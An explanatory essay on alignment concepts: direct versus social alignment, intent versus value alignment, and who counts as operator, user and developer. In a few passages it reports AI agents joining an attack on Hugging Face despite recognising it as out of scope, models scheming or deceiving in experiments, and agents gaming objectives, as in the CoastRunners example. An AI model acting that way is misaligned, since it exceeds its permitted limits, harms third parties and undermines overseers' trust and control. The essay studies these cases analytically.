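# Direct and Social Alignment: AI That Serves Its Operator and AI That Is Acceptable to Society

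## What is the difference between direct and social alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify which people. A company that runs a social network may want its software to keep users scrolling, while the users' parents, or voters who have never opened the app, want it to do something quite different. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, divides the alignment problem according to whose goals count.

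They call an AI system directly aligned if the goals it pursues fit those of its operator, whatever side effects this has on other people. Social alignment occurs when the system pursues goals "that are consistent with the broader goals of society" while "taking into account the welfare of everybody who is impacted by the system". By "operator" they mean the entity that creates, runs and controls the AI system, though they acknowledge in a footnote that these could be three different parties.

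A directly aligned AI system can still cause harm. For example, a system that empties pensioners' bank accounts for a fraudster may be perfectly aligned with its operator. Korinek and Balwit expect both direct and social alignment to matter more over time, because people are delegating to AI systems more often and at higher stakes, in settings where they are less able to check what the systems do.

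### Delegation and externalities

The definitions borrow from the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands over a task and an agent carries it out. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some decision-making authority. For example, shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. In direct alignment, the operator is the principal and the AI system is the agent.

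Korinek and Balwit call software, or anything else, an agent if its behaviour is easier to predict when one describes it as pursuing a goal. A walking robot is therefore an agent while it works and a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. They call this definition shallow, and it does not imply that the system is morally accountable.

Delegation is useful when the agent has skill, knowledge or time that the principal lacks. The agent needs some freedom of action to use these, since an assistant who must ask about every step saves no work. That freedom also lets a misaligned agent do damage.

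An externality is an effect on other people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it (or, if it benefits them, do not pay for it). The standard example is pollution. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a factory owner considers only the factory's own costs, and not the neighbours' medical bills or the tourists who stay away. The private cost of production is therefore lower than the social cost, and the factory produces too much. Companies do too little research, by contrast, because other firms learn from it without paying.

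Korinek and Balwit give examples of externalities from AI. A surveillance system intrudes on people who never consented to it, and a sales system may manipulate buyers with false pretexts. A tool for scientific discovery may benefit the public far more than its developer. They also count the fall in wages when AI systems displace workers. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through market prices, whereas most of the effects that Helbling discusses directly change what others can produce or consume. Counting both kinds makes social alignment a broad notion, since an AI system can then impose an externality on clerks just by doing clerical work well and cheaply.

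### From "control" to "alignment"

Korinek had earlier distinguished between direct and social alignment in *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, a December 2021 article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He drew on the Facebook Files, a series the Wall Street Journal had published that September based on disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Facebook used a recommendation model to predict which posts each user was most likely to engage with, and filled users' feeds accordingly. According to Haugen, the company repeatedly put engagement ahead of everything else. She said it knew from internal research that Instagram use was associated with serious increases in body-image problems among teenage girls, and did not respond adequately.

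Korinek saw two kinds of failure in this record. In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform became a source of rampant misinformation about them. Korinek called this a problem of direct control, because the company could not get its own system to do what it wanted. He put Amazon's résumé screener, which was biased against women, in the same category, along with a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting offensive tweets. He placed most of the revelations under social control, because in those cases the system did what it was meant to do, but its purpose conflicted with what society wanted.

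The 2022 paper kept the division between direct and social but replaced "control" with "alignment". Korinek and Balwit note that "control" usually covers every means of making an AI system's actions desirable, including limits on what the system can do, while "alignment" concerns its goals. The Brookings article had introduced direct control as a technical problem and social control as a governance problem, which tied each term to a kind of remedy. The later definitions specify only whose goals count, so a reader can accept them and still dispute the remedies. The paper has since appeared as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024).

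### Three steps at which delegation can fail

A principal ultimately cares about what the agent does. Korinek and Balwit identify three steps between the actions she wants and the actions she gets. First, she has to work out which goals would produce the actions she wants. Then she has to convey those goals to the agent. Finally, the agent has to turn the goals it received into actions. There is a direct alignment problem exactly when at least one of these steps goes wrong.

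Identifying the goal is hard because people want many things at once and weigh them against each other without noticing. An operator who specifies one of these goals and forgets the rest may get only what she specified. In the Brookings article, Korinek used the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without considering that this would include his food. In a more ordinary example from the 2022 paper, Mark specifies too narrow a goal for a social network's recommendation model. He builds it to maximize user engagement and "is dismayed to find out" that it also increases political polarization.

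A principal who knows what she wants can still fail to convey it to an AI system. Suppose Tim, leaving for a party at 11 p.m., tells his phone to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss and wakes him. A human assistant would have guessed whom Tim meant. Korinek and Balwit thought AI systems would probably lack the common sense for such cases, but language models have since become much better at using context. Open-ended instructions remain difficult. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which customers the agent may target or which marketing methods are off limits, so the agent must decide for itself.

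Inverse reinforcement learning combines these first two steps. An AI system infers a person's objective by observing her behaviour, so she never has to spell it out.

The paper's example of a failure at the third step is Ted, who develops a résumé-screening algorithm. To avoid racial bias, he removes the variable "race" from the training data. But the data still contain names, addresses and schools, which all correlate with race, and the past decisions in the data are biased. The system picks up the correlations and makes biased hiring decisions. Korinek and Balwit call this an implementation failure, though one could as easily blame the second step, since Ted never gave the system the goal of being fair. They admit that the steps "cannot be cleanly separated from each other", and the three are best read as a checklist of places to look for failures.

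### An agent without a will of its own

Economists studied delegation long before there were AI systems to delegate to, and it would be convenient if their remedies carried over. In the classic principal-agent problem the agent arrives with goals already in place. A manager would like a larger office and a shorter day, the owner would like profit, and the owner cannot see everything the manager does. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the agent will not always act in the principal's interest, and they sorted the resulting agency costs into three parts:

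- what the principal spends on monitoring the agent;
- what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding costs);
- the loss that the principal still suffers after all that (the residual loss).

Researchers in this tradition mostly study how to design pay, penalties and supervision so that a self-interested agent finds it worthwhile to serve someone else.

With AI the question comes earlier, because the operator or developer decides what goals the system will have. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, writes that human agents have values of their own, so some divergence from the principal's values is expected, whereas an AI system's "values" are objectives that somebody programmed. He adds that in economists' idealized model, conflicting interests need not cause trouble, because a fully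 informed principal could write a contract that makes the agent act as the principal wants. In AI, a badly specified objective can cause trouble by itself.

Kolt argues that bonuses and fines address motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a bonus would not help a customer-service agent that gives wrong information about company policy in answer to an unfamiliar question. Programmers could in principle build an AI agent that cares about money, but it would then have interests of its own that could conflict with its user's, and the law of agency exists to contain that kind of conflict.

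Both accounts may make AI agents sound easier to control than they are. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their objectives, so a system can end up with tendencies that nobody chose. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest as limited but growing, and he cites experiments in which models schemed or deceived. The more such evidence accumulates, the more an AI system resembles the self-interested manager in economists' models, and the more relevant their concern with monitoring becomes. Korinek and Balwit also see the difference between human and AI agents as one of degree. In their view, employers use bonuses because they cannot rewrite an employee's mind, but people do sometimes change one another's minds in this way, as when parents instil values in their children or officers inspire their soldiers.

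### The same recommender, told twice

Mark's story has a second version. He builds the same model for the same purpose, and it again drives up polarization. This time, when he finds out, "he does not change course". Korinek and Balwit classify this as a failure of social alignment. The system achieved the goal that Mark gave it, and society bore the cost. (Both versions take for granted that the recommender causes the polarization; whether real ones do is an empirical question.)

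The two versions can have the same code, feeds and effect on politics, and differ only in Mark's attitude. The system fails at direct alignment only if Mark is dismayed by that effect. The harm to everyone else is the same in both versions, so by the paper's own definitions both are failures of social alignment, although the paper mentions this failure in only one.

This makes direct alignment hard to judge from outside, because an operator whose product has caused a scandal has every reason to say he is dismayed. Korinek and Balwit offer a partial test. They observe that goals and actions are two descriptions of the same thing, so we can infer what someone wants from what he does. By that test, a Mark who says he regrets the polarization but leaves the model running for another two years belongs in the second story.

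A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how much turns on the operator's attitude. Suppose Mark can run his recommender in two ways.

| Version | Mark's gain | Harm to others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank posts by engagement alone | $10 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| Rank by engagement, but mark down divisive posts | $8 million | $3 million | +$5 million |

If Mark cares only about his own gain, he picks the first version, because he gains $10 million from it rather than $8 million. If society simply adds up gains and losses, it prefers the second by $20 million. Let *a* be the weight Mark gives to a dollar of harm to somebody else. In millions of dollars, the first version is then worth 10 − 25*a* to him and the second 8 − 3*a*. These are equal when *a* = 1/11, or about nine cents on the dollar. If Mark cares less than that, he wants pure engagement ranking,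 and a system that delivers it has direct alignment. The same system lacks direct alignment if he cares more. At *a* = 1, he counts others' losses exactly as he counts his own, so he ranks the two versions as society does, and a system that served him would also serve society. Korinek and Balwit call such a person a perfect altruist.

The better version still does $3 million of harm. This is consistent with their view, because they ask only that somebody take proper account of externalities, not that externalities fall to zero. An AI system that creates a great deal of value may be well worth having even if it displaces some jobs, while many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to run at all. Adding up dollars across people is only one way to score an outcome, and it is a harder question whether society has goals precise enough for any such sum.

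### Four combinations

Since a system can succeed or fail on each count separately, there are four possible cases.

| | Consistent with society's goals | At odds with society's goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves its operator** | A research tool makes money for its developer and speeds up discoveries from which the public gains even more. | Mark's recommender maximizes engagement and polarizes voters, and Mark is content. |
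| **Fails its operator** | A fraudster tells an AI system to write letters that will trick pensioners, and it declines. | Ted wants fair hiring, and his screener turns applicants away on grounds that track their race. |

When an operator means harm, as a fraudster does, a system that fails him protects other people. People tend to overlook this case because "misaligned" sounds bad for everyone. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the opposite danger, in which malicious actors have powerful AI systems that are aligned to them. It proposes that governments prevent such actors from developing very capable systems of their own. Kolt adds that research aimed only at making AI agents loyal to a single user, with no further constraints, might embolden people with nefarious uses in mind.

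Society can avoid harm here in two ways. The AI system may refuse the fraudster's request because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, or it may try to help and write the letters badly. Pensioners keep their savings in both cases, but only the refusal counts as social alignment, because social alignment depends on which goals the system pursues. The failed attempt protects pensioners only by luck, and only until the fraudster gets a more capable model.

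The operator does not have to be a criminal, either. In Kolt's example, an AI agent runs an online business and, to raise profits, charges some customers unfairly high prices or buys from suppliers who do serious environmental damage, and the owner may be perfectly satisfied with it.

### Better implementation, and governance

Korinek and Balwit conclude from these two definitions that solutions to the direct problem "center around more robust implementation", while social problems typically come from conflicts between what an individual wants and what the group wants, which need governance. They use "governance" to mean social norms and laws that constrain operators, and new norms that apply to AI systems themselves.

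Mark's limited figures support the claim. If he is indifferent to polarization, better engineering will not make him switch to the second version, because the first already does what he wants. A tax could change his choice. According to Helbling, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments charge polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. With such a tax, Mark would lose $15 million on the first version and earn $5 million on the second, so he would switch even if he still didn't care about polarization.

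Other writers have drawn a similar distinction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates "Task Reliability" from "Social Judiciousness" and holds that judging social judiciousness requires looking beyond the model to the social relations around it. LaCroix goes further and treats all alignment as a problem of governance, not only engineering, because someone always has to decide for whom a system is aligned and what can be sacrificed to align it.

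The two remedies overlap more than the abstract of the 2022 paper suggests. In his Brookings article, Korinek wanted a federal agency to fund research on direct control as well, because private companies hold most of the computing power and talent but have too little incentive to invest in work that benefits everyone. This would use governance to address the technical problem. Social alignment also requires technical work. Korinek and Balwit say that the difficulties of direct alignment apply to social alignment too, and that the key difference is in the first step, where the goal must come from society instead of one operator. Governance can supply that goal, but someone must still convey it to a machine and get the machine to act on it. For example, a law against biased hiring does little for Ted's applicants until Ted learns how to stop his screener from working out their race from their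 addresses.

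## How do the two levels relate to intent alignment and value alignment?

Direct and social alignment, the terms Korinek and Balwit introduced, are not simply new names for intent and value alignment, which were already in common use. Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what a given person or group wants it to do. Value alignment means that it acts on values, though writers differ on whether these are a community's values or values that are right in themselves.

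John Nay's *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (2022) lists six goals that an AI system could be aligned with. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks, and x-risk is existential risk, such as human extinction.) Nay classes five of them as types of intent alignment because they concern only a person and that person's AI system, and he argues that researchers should aim for alignment with society instead.

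Direct and social alignment differ in whose goals count, while intent and value alignment differ mostly in what kind of goal counts. Either kind of goal can belong to one person or to millions. Equating direct alignment with intent alignment, and social alignment with value alignment, therefore confuses two questions, though it works in simple cases.

### Trying to do what someone wants

The best-known definition of intent alignment comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, he called an AI system aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do" (as quoted by Korinek and Balwit).

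This definition is about motives. A human assistant might buy her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, when he actually prefers oranges. She is still aligned with him, because she is trying to get him whatever he wants and has only guessed wrong about what that is. (Philosophers would say that she wants what he wants *de dicto*, meaning under that description, even though the particular thing she is after is not what he wants.) Learning more about his tastes would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

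Leaving competence out is useful for two reasons. A well-intentioned AI system can blunder, but it is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a capable system with other aims. Making a system well-intentioned probably also takes different research from making it more knowledgeable. The drawback is that some hard problems then count as competence problems. For example, an AI system might need great skill to help people understand their own values, or to protect those values from manipulation by other AI systems. A reader could wrongly conclude that this work can wait, but the separation doesn't imply that competence matters less than intent.

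Other researchers use "alignment" in nearly the opposite way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes a usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a system in this sense means making it better at those tasks, which Christiano left out of his definition.

### Six possible targets

Value alignment is harder to define. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that "value" can mean many things. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted machines to have the purpose that we "really desire". More recent authors have wanted AI systems to follow "human values", or the user's "intentions". These goals differ, because a person can intend something she would not desire if she thought about it, and desire something she believes to be wrong.

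Gabriel distinguishes six targets. The definitions below follow his closely.

| Target | The AI system does… | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | It takes me too literally. |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm. |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour suggests I prefer | I often choose things that are bad for me. |
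| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Somebody has to guess what that is. |
| Interests | what is objectively best for me | It may overrule me for my own good. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | People disagree about morality. |

Instructions can fail to capture what the person giving them wants. For example, researchers trained an agent to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found that it could collect points by going in circles, so it kept circling and never finished the race.

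Revealed preferences matter most in practice because developers can collect them cheaply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving people what their clicks suggest they want. But a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has never had much may ask for little. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, adds that people have preferences about how others should behave. An AI system that served those preferences would help its user interfere in other people's lives.

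Five of Gabriel's six definitions contain the word "I" or "my", and he says he focuses mainly on cases with one person and one agent. Even under the sixth, the individual can define what is moral. An AI system that acts on one person's moral convictions would therefore be value-aligned in this sense, regardless of what others think of them.

Gabriel also distinguishes a minimalist version of value alignment, which ties AI systems to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist version, which aligns them with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. Only the maximalist version requires a society-wide answer. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) calls the richer ideal "social value alignment" and notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator.

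*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that research on value alignment rarely tries to define values, while companies market "value-aligned" products to governments around the world. Without a definition, a government that buys such a product may not know whose values it reflects.

### Who are "we"?

Korinek and Balwit reviewed earlier definitions of alignment and asked whose goals each one concerned. They read Christiano's definition of intent alignment as largely about direct alignment, since the operator may want something that does great harm to others.

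In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. In Nay's account, an AI system would predict what idealized versions of people would want, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and look for desires that converge. Nay calls this a non-democratic version of societal alignment because nobody votes on the result. Living people might even reject it. The proposal belongs with social alignment because it is about everyone, but it does not follow the preferences that society has now.

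Korinek and Balwit found other definitions unclear:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, worried in 2019 about machines whose objectives are "imperfectly aligned with our own".
- Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), wants models that capture "our norms and values" and, above all, "do what we want".
- Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called an agent "impact aligned" in 2020 if it takes no actions that "we" would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
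- Christiano himself wrote elsewhere in 2018 of aligning AI systems with "human interests", without specifying which humans.

"We" could mean all of humanity, some representative group, or just the person using the AI. Hubinger's version also leaves open how many of us have to agree that an action is bad. Mark's recommender does what we want if "we" are the people who run the social network and are content with it, but not if "we" are voters who dislike the polarization it causes.

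### Two questions and one grid

A phrase like "aligned with human values" therefore doesn't specify what the target is or whose values count. LaCroix makes the same complaint about the standard description of alignment. The grid below separates the two questions, with the owner of the goal on one side and the kind of goal on the other. The cases are invented, except for Tim's phone call and coherent extrapolated volition.

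| | What they ask for or intend | What their behaviour suggests they prefer | What they would want if better informed | What they hold to be morally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One operator** | Tim says "call Jon", and his phone works out that he means his brother. | Tim often gambles after midnight, so his assistant opens a betting site for him. | The assistant keeps Tim off the site, because he regrets his bets every morning. | A vegan café owner's AI system leaves meat off the menu, although it would sell. |
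| **Society** | A tax agency's AI system applies a law as the legislature meant it. | A city's planning system adds road lanes because most people drive. | Coherent extrapolated volition. | A hiring system ignores applicants' race because society holds racial discrimination to be wrong. |

Direct and social alignment are the upper and lower rows of the grid, and intent and value alignment are its left and right columns. Direct alignment is therefore not the same as intent alignment, and social alignment is not the same as value alignment, though they will seem the same to someone who thinks only of Tim's phone (upper left) and the hiring system (lower right). The café owner's system belongs in the upper right because it acts on moral values that are hers alone. The tax agency's system belongs in the lower left because it carries out society's intentions whether or not the law is just.

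For a more serious case than the café owner's, suppose a religious zealot sincerely believes he has a duty to silence heretics, and his AI system gets their websites taken down. The system acts on his deepest values, but it would be hard to call it socially aligned.

The columns also blend into one another. "What H wants" could cover anything from Tim's request to what he would want on reflection, and an assistant that understands him better will attend more to what he cares about in the long run. This moves the system to the right along the upper row, which is why some people conclude that intent alignment, done well enough, turns into value alignment. But the system stays in the upper row, because it still serves Tim however well it understands him.

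### Direct alignment without intent alignment, and the reverse

A system can be intent-aligned without being directly aligned, even when there is only one person to please. For Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment fails if any of the three steps of delegation goes wrong, including the last, in which the system turns its goal into actions. Intent alignment requires only that the system try to do what its operator wants. When Tim's phone woke his boss at 11 p.m., direct alignment failed because the phone had misunderstood him. But it was still trying to do what Tim wanted, if a phone can be said to try to do anything, so it was intent-aligned.

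A system can also understand the goal perfectly and crash before achieving it. Korinek and Balwit concede in a footnote that perhaps this should not count as a failure of alignment. Their short definition mentions only the goals the system pursues, so it fits that view better than their three steps do. Someone who wants direct alignment to mean nearly the same as intent alignment can drop the third step, but would lose much of what Korinek and Balwit say about getting AI systems to work.

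Some failures count under both definitions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent navigated competently but was pursuing the wrong goal.

Direct alignment can also exist without intent alignment, though this is less obvious. In the version of Mark's story where he is content with his recommender, it maximizes engagement and he wants engagement, so its goals are consistent with his. But it isn't trying to do what Mark wants. If he changed his mind, it would keep maximizing engagement until somebody rewrote it, whereas Christiano's well-meaning assistant would notice the change and ask what he wanted. A recommender may be too simple to be described as "trying"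 to do anything, but the same thing could happen with a very capable system whose fixed goal happened to suit its operator. The operator might not discover the difference until he tried to change what the system was doing.

### What society prefers and what is right

Social alignment also differs from value alignment because it doesn't require society to be right. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings of options on which society generally agrees. (How to derive such rankings from millions of people's preferences is a separate problem.) Society also decides who counts, because a socially aligned system considers those affected only "to the extent that society views this as desirable".

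Factory farming is an example. Many people say they dislike causing animals to suffer, and most of them eat meat anyway. In a society that had accepted factory farming in exchange for cheap chicken, an AI system that cut the farms' costs could be socially aligned, even though someone who thinks the suffering of chickens matters would call it a moral disaster.

Social preferences also change. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that views on gender and sexuality that were common decades ago may no longer be acceptable today. An AI system that served social preferences in 1955 would have helped enforce those views. Großmann adds that AI systems may shift the preferences by which people later judge them. For example, if talking to AI agents all day makes people more willing to let them act on their own, the same system could be too independent for its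 first users but acceptable to later ones.

One response is to build AI systems that do what is right, whatever society thinks. This would alarm Korinek and Balwit. They accept that a perfect altruist could achieve social alignment by giving an AI system her own goals, but they say she becomes "a dictator" if she is wrong about what society prefers or if its preferences change. Someone who believes in moral truths may see it as a success when an AI system overrules a badly mistaken society, while Korinek and Balwit would see a loss of democratic control.

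Gabriel takes a position between these. He argues that studying what people choose or believe isn't enough alone to discover what AI systems ought to do, since people could be mistaken. He wants developers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than pick the true moral theory and install it. This leaves open what makes a process for choosing those principles fair. His position is closer to social alignment than to moral truth, although it requires more than following society's present preferences.

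### Which should developers aim for?

The main argument for aiming at intent alignment first is that it is easier. The developer picks a person or a small group whose instructions the system should follow, instead of having to define human values. The system then needs only a fairly good idea of what those people mean, which language models already have. If the system gets something wrong, its operators can ask it to explain its goals, tell it to check with them before doing anything drastic, and shut it down if they don't like the answers. If a system acts on its own values instead, an error in those values is much harder to fix, because the system may have no reason to let anyone change them.

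Developers are also more likely to choose intent alignment than value alignment. Nearly everyone prefers their own values to an average of everybody's, and the people who run AI companies probably do too. An obedient system could also later help its operators align its successors with broader values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* likewise suggests that the ability to follow instructions and understand preferences may be a step towards social value alignment.

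The idea of an agent that wants, above everything else, whatever some other person wants is coherent, even though no human being is like that. The common objection that a truly intelligent agent will have goals of its own and won't simply follow orders assumes that artificial minds must resemble human ones. Whether developers can build such an obedient agent is a separate question. An agent can understand an instruction and still not obey it, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents recognized the attack as unintended and took part anyway. One agent noted that it was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. An instruction to check with a human first is useful only if the system follows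 that instruction too.

Nay thinks, though, that developers could make matters worse if they succeed at intent alignment. Many people would have powerful AI systems that faithfully carried out their intentions, and these intentions would conflict. The systems would act far too quickly for courts, elections or negotiations to settle the conflicts. He also thinks that another AI system could not judge them, because the people affected would accept a ruling only from a process they endorsed, and only democratic procedures driven by humans can provide one. He concludes that the risk of an existential catastrophe is much higher with intent-aligned AGI than with societally aligned AGI.

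Nay also argues that it matters which kind of alignment comes first. Whoever has an intent-aligned AGI would have a great deal of power and would have to give some of it up if AI systems started to serve society instead, so they would have the motive and the means to block social alignment. Nay wants researchers to begin with systems that take in shared values from democratic sources such as legislation, regulation and court opinions, and to update them regularly.

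One of several objections from Nay's readers was that researchers focus on intent because of a more basic fear that a sufficiently powerful AI system, trained by current methods, could not faithfully pursue any goal without starting to seek power. Nay answered that this would be just as much of a problem for social alignment. He is right, but his answer also supports the objection. If nobody knows how to make a system pursue any goal reliably, that problem comes before the choice between one person's goals and society's, and the solution would serve either.

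Another reader argued that sufficiently strong intent alignment implies societal alignment, because every request carries an unspoken condition that the system should not disrupt the social order. If I ask for a strawberry, I don't want traffic to stop while I get it. Nay replied that many people do want to disrupt the social order. Everyday requests do carry the unspoken condition, and an AI system that respects it will avoid a lot of careless harm, but a fraudster's request doesn't carry it where his victims are concerned.

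Others base their hopes on who gets the technology. A thoughtful and altruistic team could use an intent-aligned AGI to speed up its moral reflection and then act on the results. Alternatively, wide distribution could keep any small group from gaining too much power. Nay noticed that these hopes depend on opposite circumstances, and he expected something in between. Like Korinek and Balwit's altruist, the altruistic team might misjudge what everyone else wants.

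*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time, rather than finishing one kind of alignment before starting on the other. It would do this using models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing preferences. This avoids Nay's problem of sequence, but it requires reforming companies and regulators as fast as developers improve their models.

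One can also argue that successful alignment would not be a moral achievement. AI systems that do what people want would make people much richer, but ordinary households spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and only a small part on charity. People who hire a worker want him to work for them, not for humanity as a whole, and people who buy an AI system will probably want the same. Aligned systems may well obey the law and respect social norms, but these norms come from the same people, most of whom still eat meat. If AI systems that could suffer turned out to be more productive, their owners might have a reason to let them suffer.

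This prediction about how people will behave could be wrong. Selfish wants might run out once everyone is very rich, leaving the rest for moral causes, although people today are far richer than their ancestors without obviously being more generous. A stronger objection is that people sometimes choose to be restrained. They hire trainers to make them exercise, and they vote for taxes that they would not pay voluntarily. They might similarly agree to AI systems that limit everyone's selfishness, including their own. The result would be social alignment, even though each of them would have bought a more selfish system if choosing alone.

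### Judging alignment by what happens

Official usage has not settled on whose goals count or which kind of goals. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it tends to act against people's intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, those people may be its developers, its users, a particular community or the whole of society. The definition therefore covers the entire grid. The same system can be aligned in one context and misaligned in another, so the word "misaligned" is ambiguous unless the writer says with whom. On competence, the definition is closer to Christiano's because it concerns what a system tends to do with its abilities, and the report discusses unreliable systems in a separate section.

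Großmann argues against skipping these questions and calling a system misaligned whenever it causes serious harm. An aligned system can do harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned one may never get the chance to do any. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 AI systems are misaligned, and that 3 of these cause serious harm, as do 5 of the 90 aligned ones. Harm is still evidence of misalignment, because 3 of the 8 harmful systems are misaligned, or about 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the systems. But an inspector who looked only at harm would wrongly label five aligned systems as misaligned and miss seven misaligned ones.

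Intentions make the problem worse because nobody can observe them directly. An intention could be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed if asked. If nobody specifies it beforehand, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards and blame it on misalignment. Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in the year 2000. At the time, this would have looked like good work. If Transformers later contributed to some catastrophe, anyone judging by consequences would have to call the original system misaligned, even though it had done what people wanted decades earlier.

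He proposes to judge alignment as courts judge negligence, by what people could have known at the time, and against a target set in advance. This would help with Mark's recommender, whose direct alignment depends on how Mark feels about polarization. If he had written down before the launch how much polarization he would accept, his later dismay would not affect whether it was directly aligned. Social alignment is harder to test this way. Laws state some of society's preferences in advance, but people often discover that they object to something only after a company has done it.

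## Who counts as the operator, and where do users and developers fit?

Direct alignment means serving the operator, so it matters who the operator is. Korinek and Balwit use one term for an AI system's creator, operator and controller, although separating these roles makes alignment more complex. Facebook filled all three roles for its own feed, so the simplification matters little there. It works less well for chatbots, because the firm offering a chatbot to customers has often licensed the underlying model from another firm.

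Suppose an AI lab builds a language model, and a website for used cars turns it into an assistant for sellers. Dana uses the assistant to sell her car to Omar, who never interacts with the assistant. The lab is the developer, the website is the deployer, Dana is the user, and Omar is a third party.

Everyone except Omar has some control over the assistant. The lab can retrain the model, the website writes the assistant's standing instructions and can switch it off, and Dana decides what to ask for. But they want different things. The lab charges the website for every word the model writes, the website earns money when sellers pay to promote their adverts, and Dana wants a good price for her car. An assistant can serve one of them and fail the other two, so calling it "directly aligned" means little unless you say with whom.

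Separate roles also make failures harder to trace. Suppose the website instructs the assistant to help sellers close deals quickly, meaning only that it should answer their questions promptly. The lab has trained the model to take instructions literally, so the assistant urges Dana to accept the first low offer. The website and the lab can each blame the other, because the instruction and the training both contributed. A single operator would have nobody else to blame for conveying the goal badly. Developers try to prevent some of these conflicts by publishing rules about whose instructions their models should follow.

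### Is the user an operator or a bystander?

Dana can fit into Korinek and Balwit's scheme in two ways. If she is the operator, an assistant that talks her into a bad deal fails at direct alignment. If the website is the operator, the deal may be just what the operator wanted, and Dana is one of the people the system harms. Korinek and Balwit usually take this second view of users. They count customers deceived by a sales system as victims of an externality, along with job applicants unfairly rejected by a screening system.

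Who counts as the operator affects whether an AI system is directly aligned, but not whether it is socially aligned, because social alignment takes everyone into account, including the operator.

Neither place suits Dana very well. She has less control than the website, but more than Omar. An externality falls on people who have not agreed to it, but Dana, unlike Omar, accepted the website's terms, gets free help with her advert and could sell her car elsewhere. However, her agreement means little if she doesn't know that the assistant is steering her towards whatever earns the website money.

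### Four parties instead of two

In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI assistant, the user, the developer and society. Developers can be companies, researchers, collectives or states, and they usually want something besides satisfied users, such as profit, national advantage or a good reputation. Society includes users and non-users. An assistant should be loyal to its user, but not so loyal that it harms other people.

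Gabriel and Keeling consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

- itself at the user's expense, for example by manipulating her to serve its own goals;
- itself at society's expense, for example by manipulating her in a way that spreads misinformation;
- the user at society's expense, for example by helping her dominate other people;
- the developer at the user's expense, for example by manipulating her to serve the developer's goals;
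- the developer at society's expense, for example by undermining valuable institutions;
- society at the user's expense, for example by restricting her freedom too much for the sake of national security.

They add two kinds of failure that benefit nobody. An assistant may break down and harm its user, or it may harm society through unfairness.

The table applies both schemes to Dana's assistant. Gabriel and Keeling have no separate category for deployers, but they describe developers as giving an assistant goals and limits. The website does this for Dana's assistant, so the table counts the website as a developer.

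| What the assistant does | Does it serve the website? | Does it serve Dana? | Is it consistent with society's goals? | Four-party account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Dana's request, it leaves a gearbox fault out of her advert. | Not if the website wants honest adverts | Yes | No | Favours the user at society's expense |
| It falsely tells Dana that her car won't sell without paid promotion. | Yes | No | No | Favours the developer at the user's expense |
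| It sends all sellers' private messages to the police, who are looking for stolen cars. | No, because sellers leave | No | Depends on how society ranks privacy against catching thieves | Favours society at the user's expense, if this is disproportionate |
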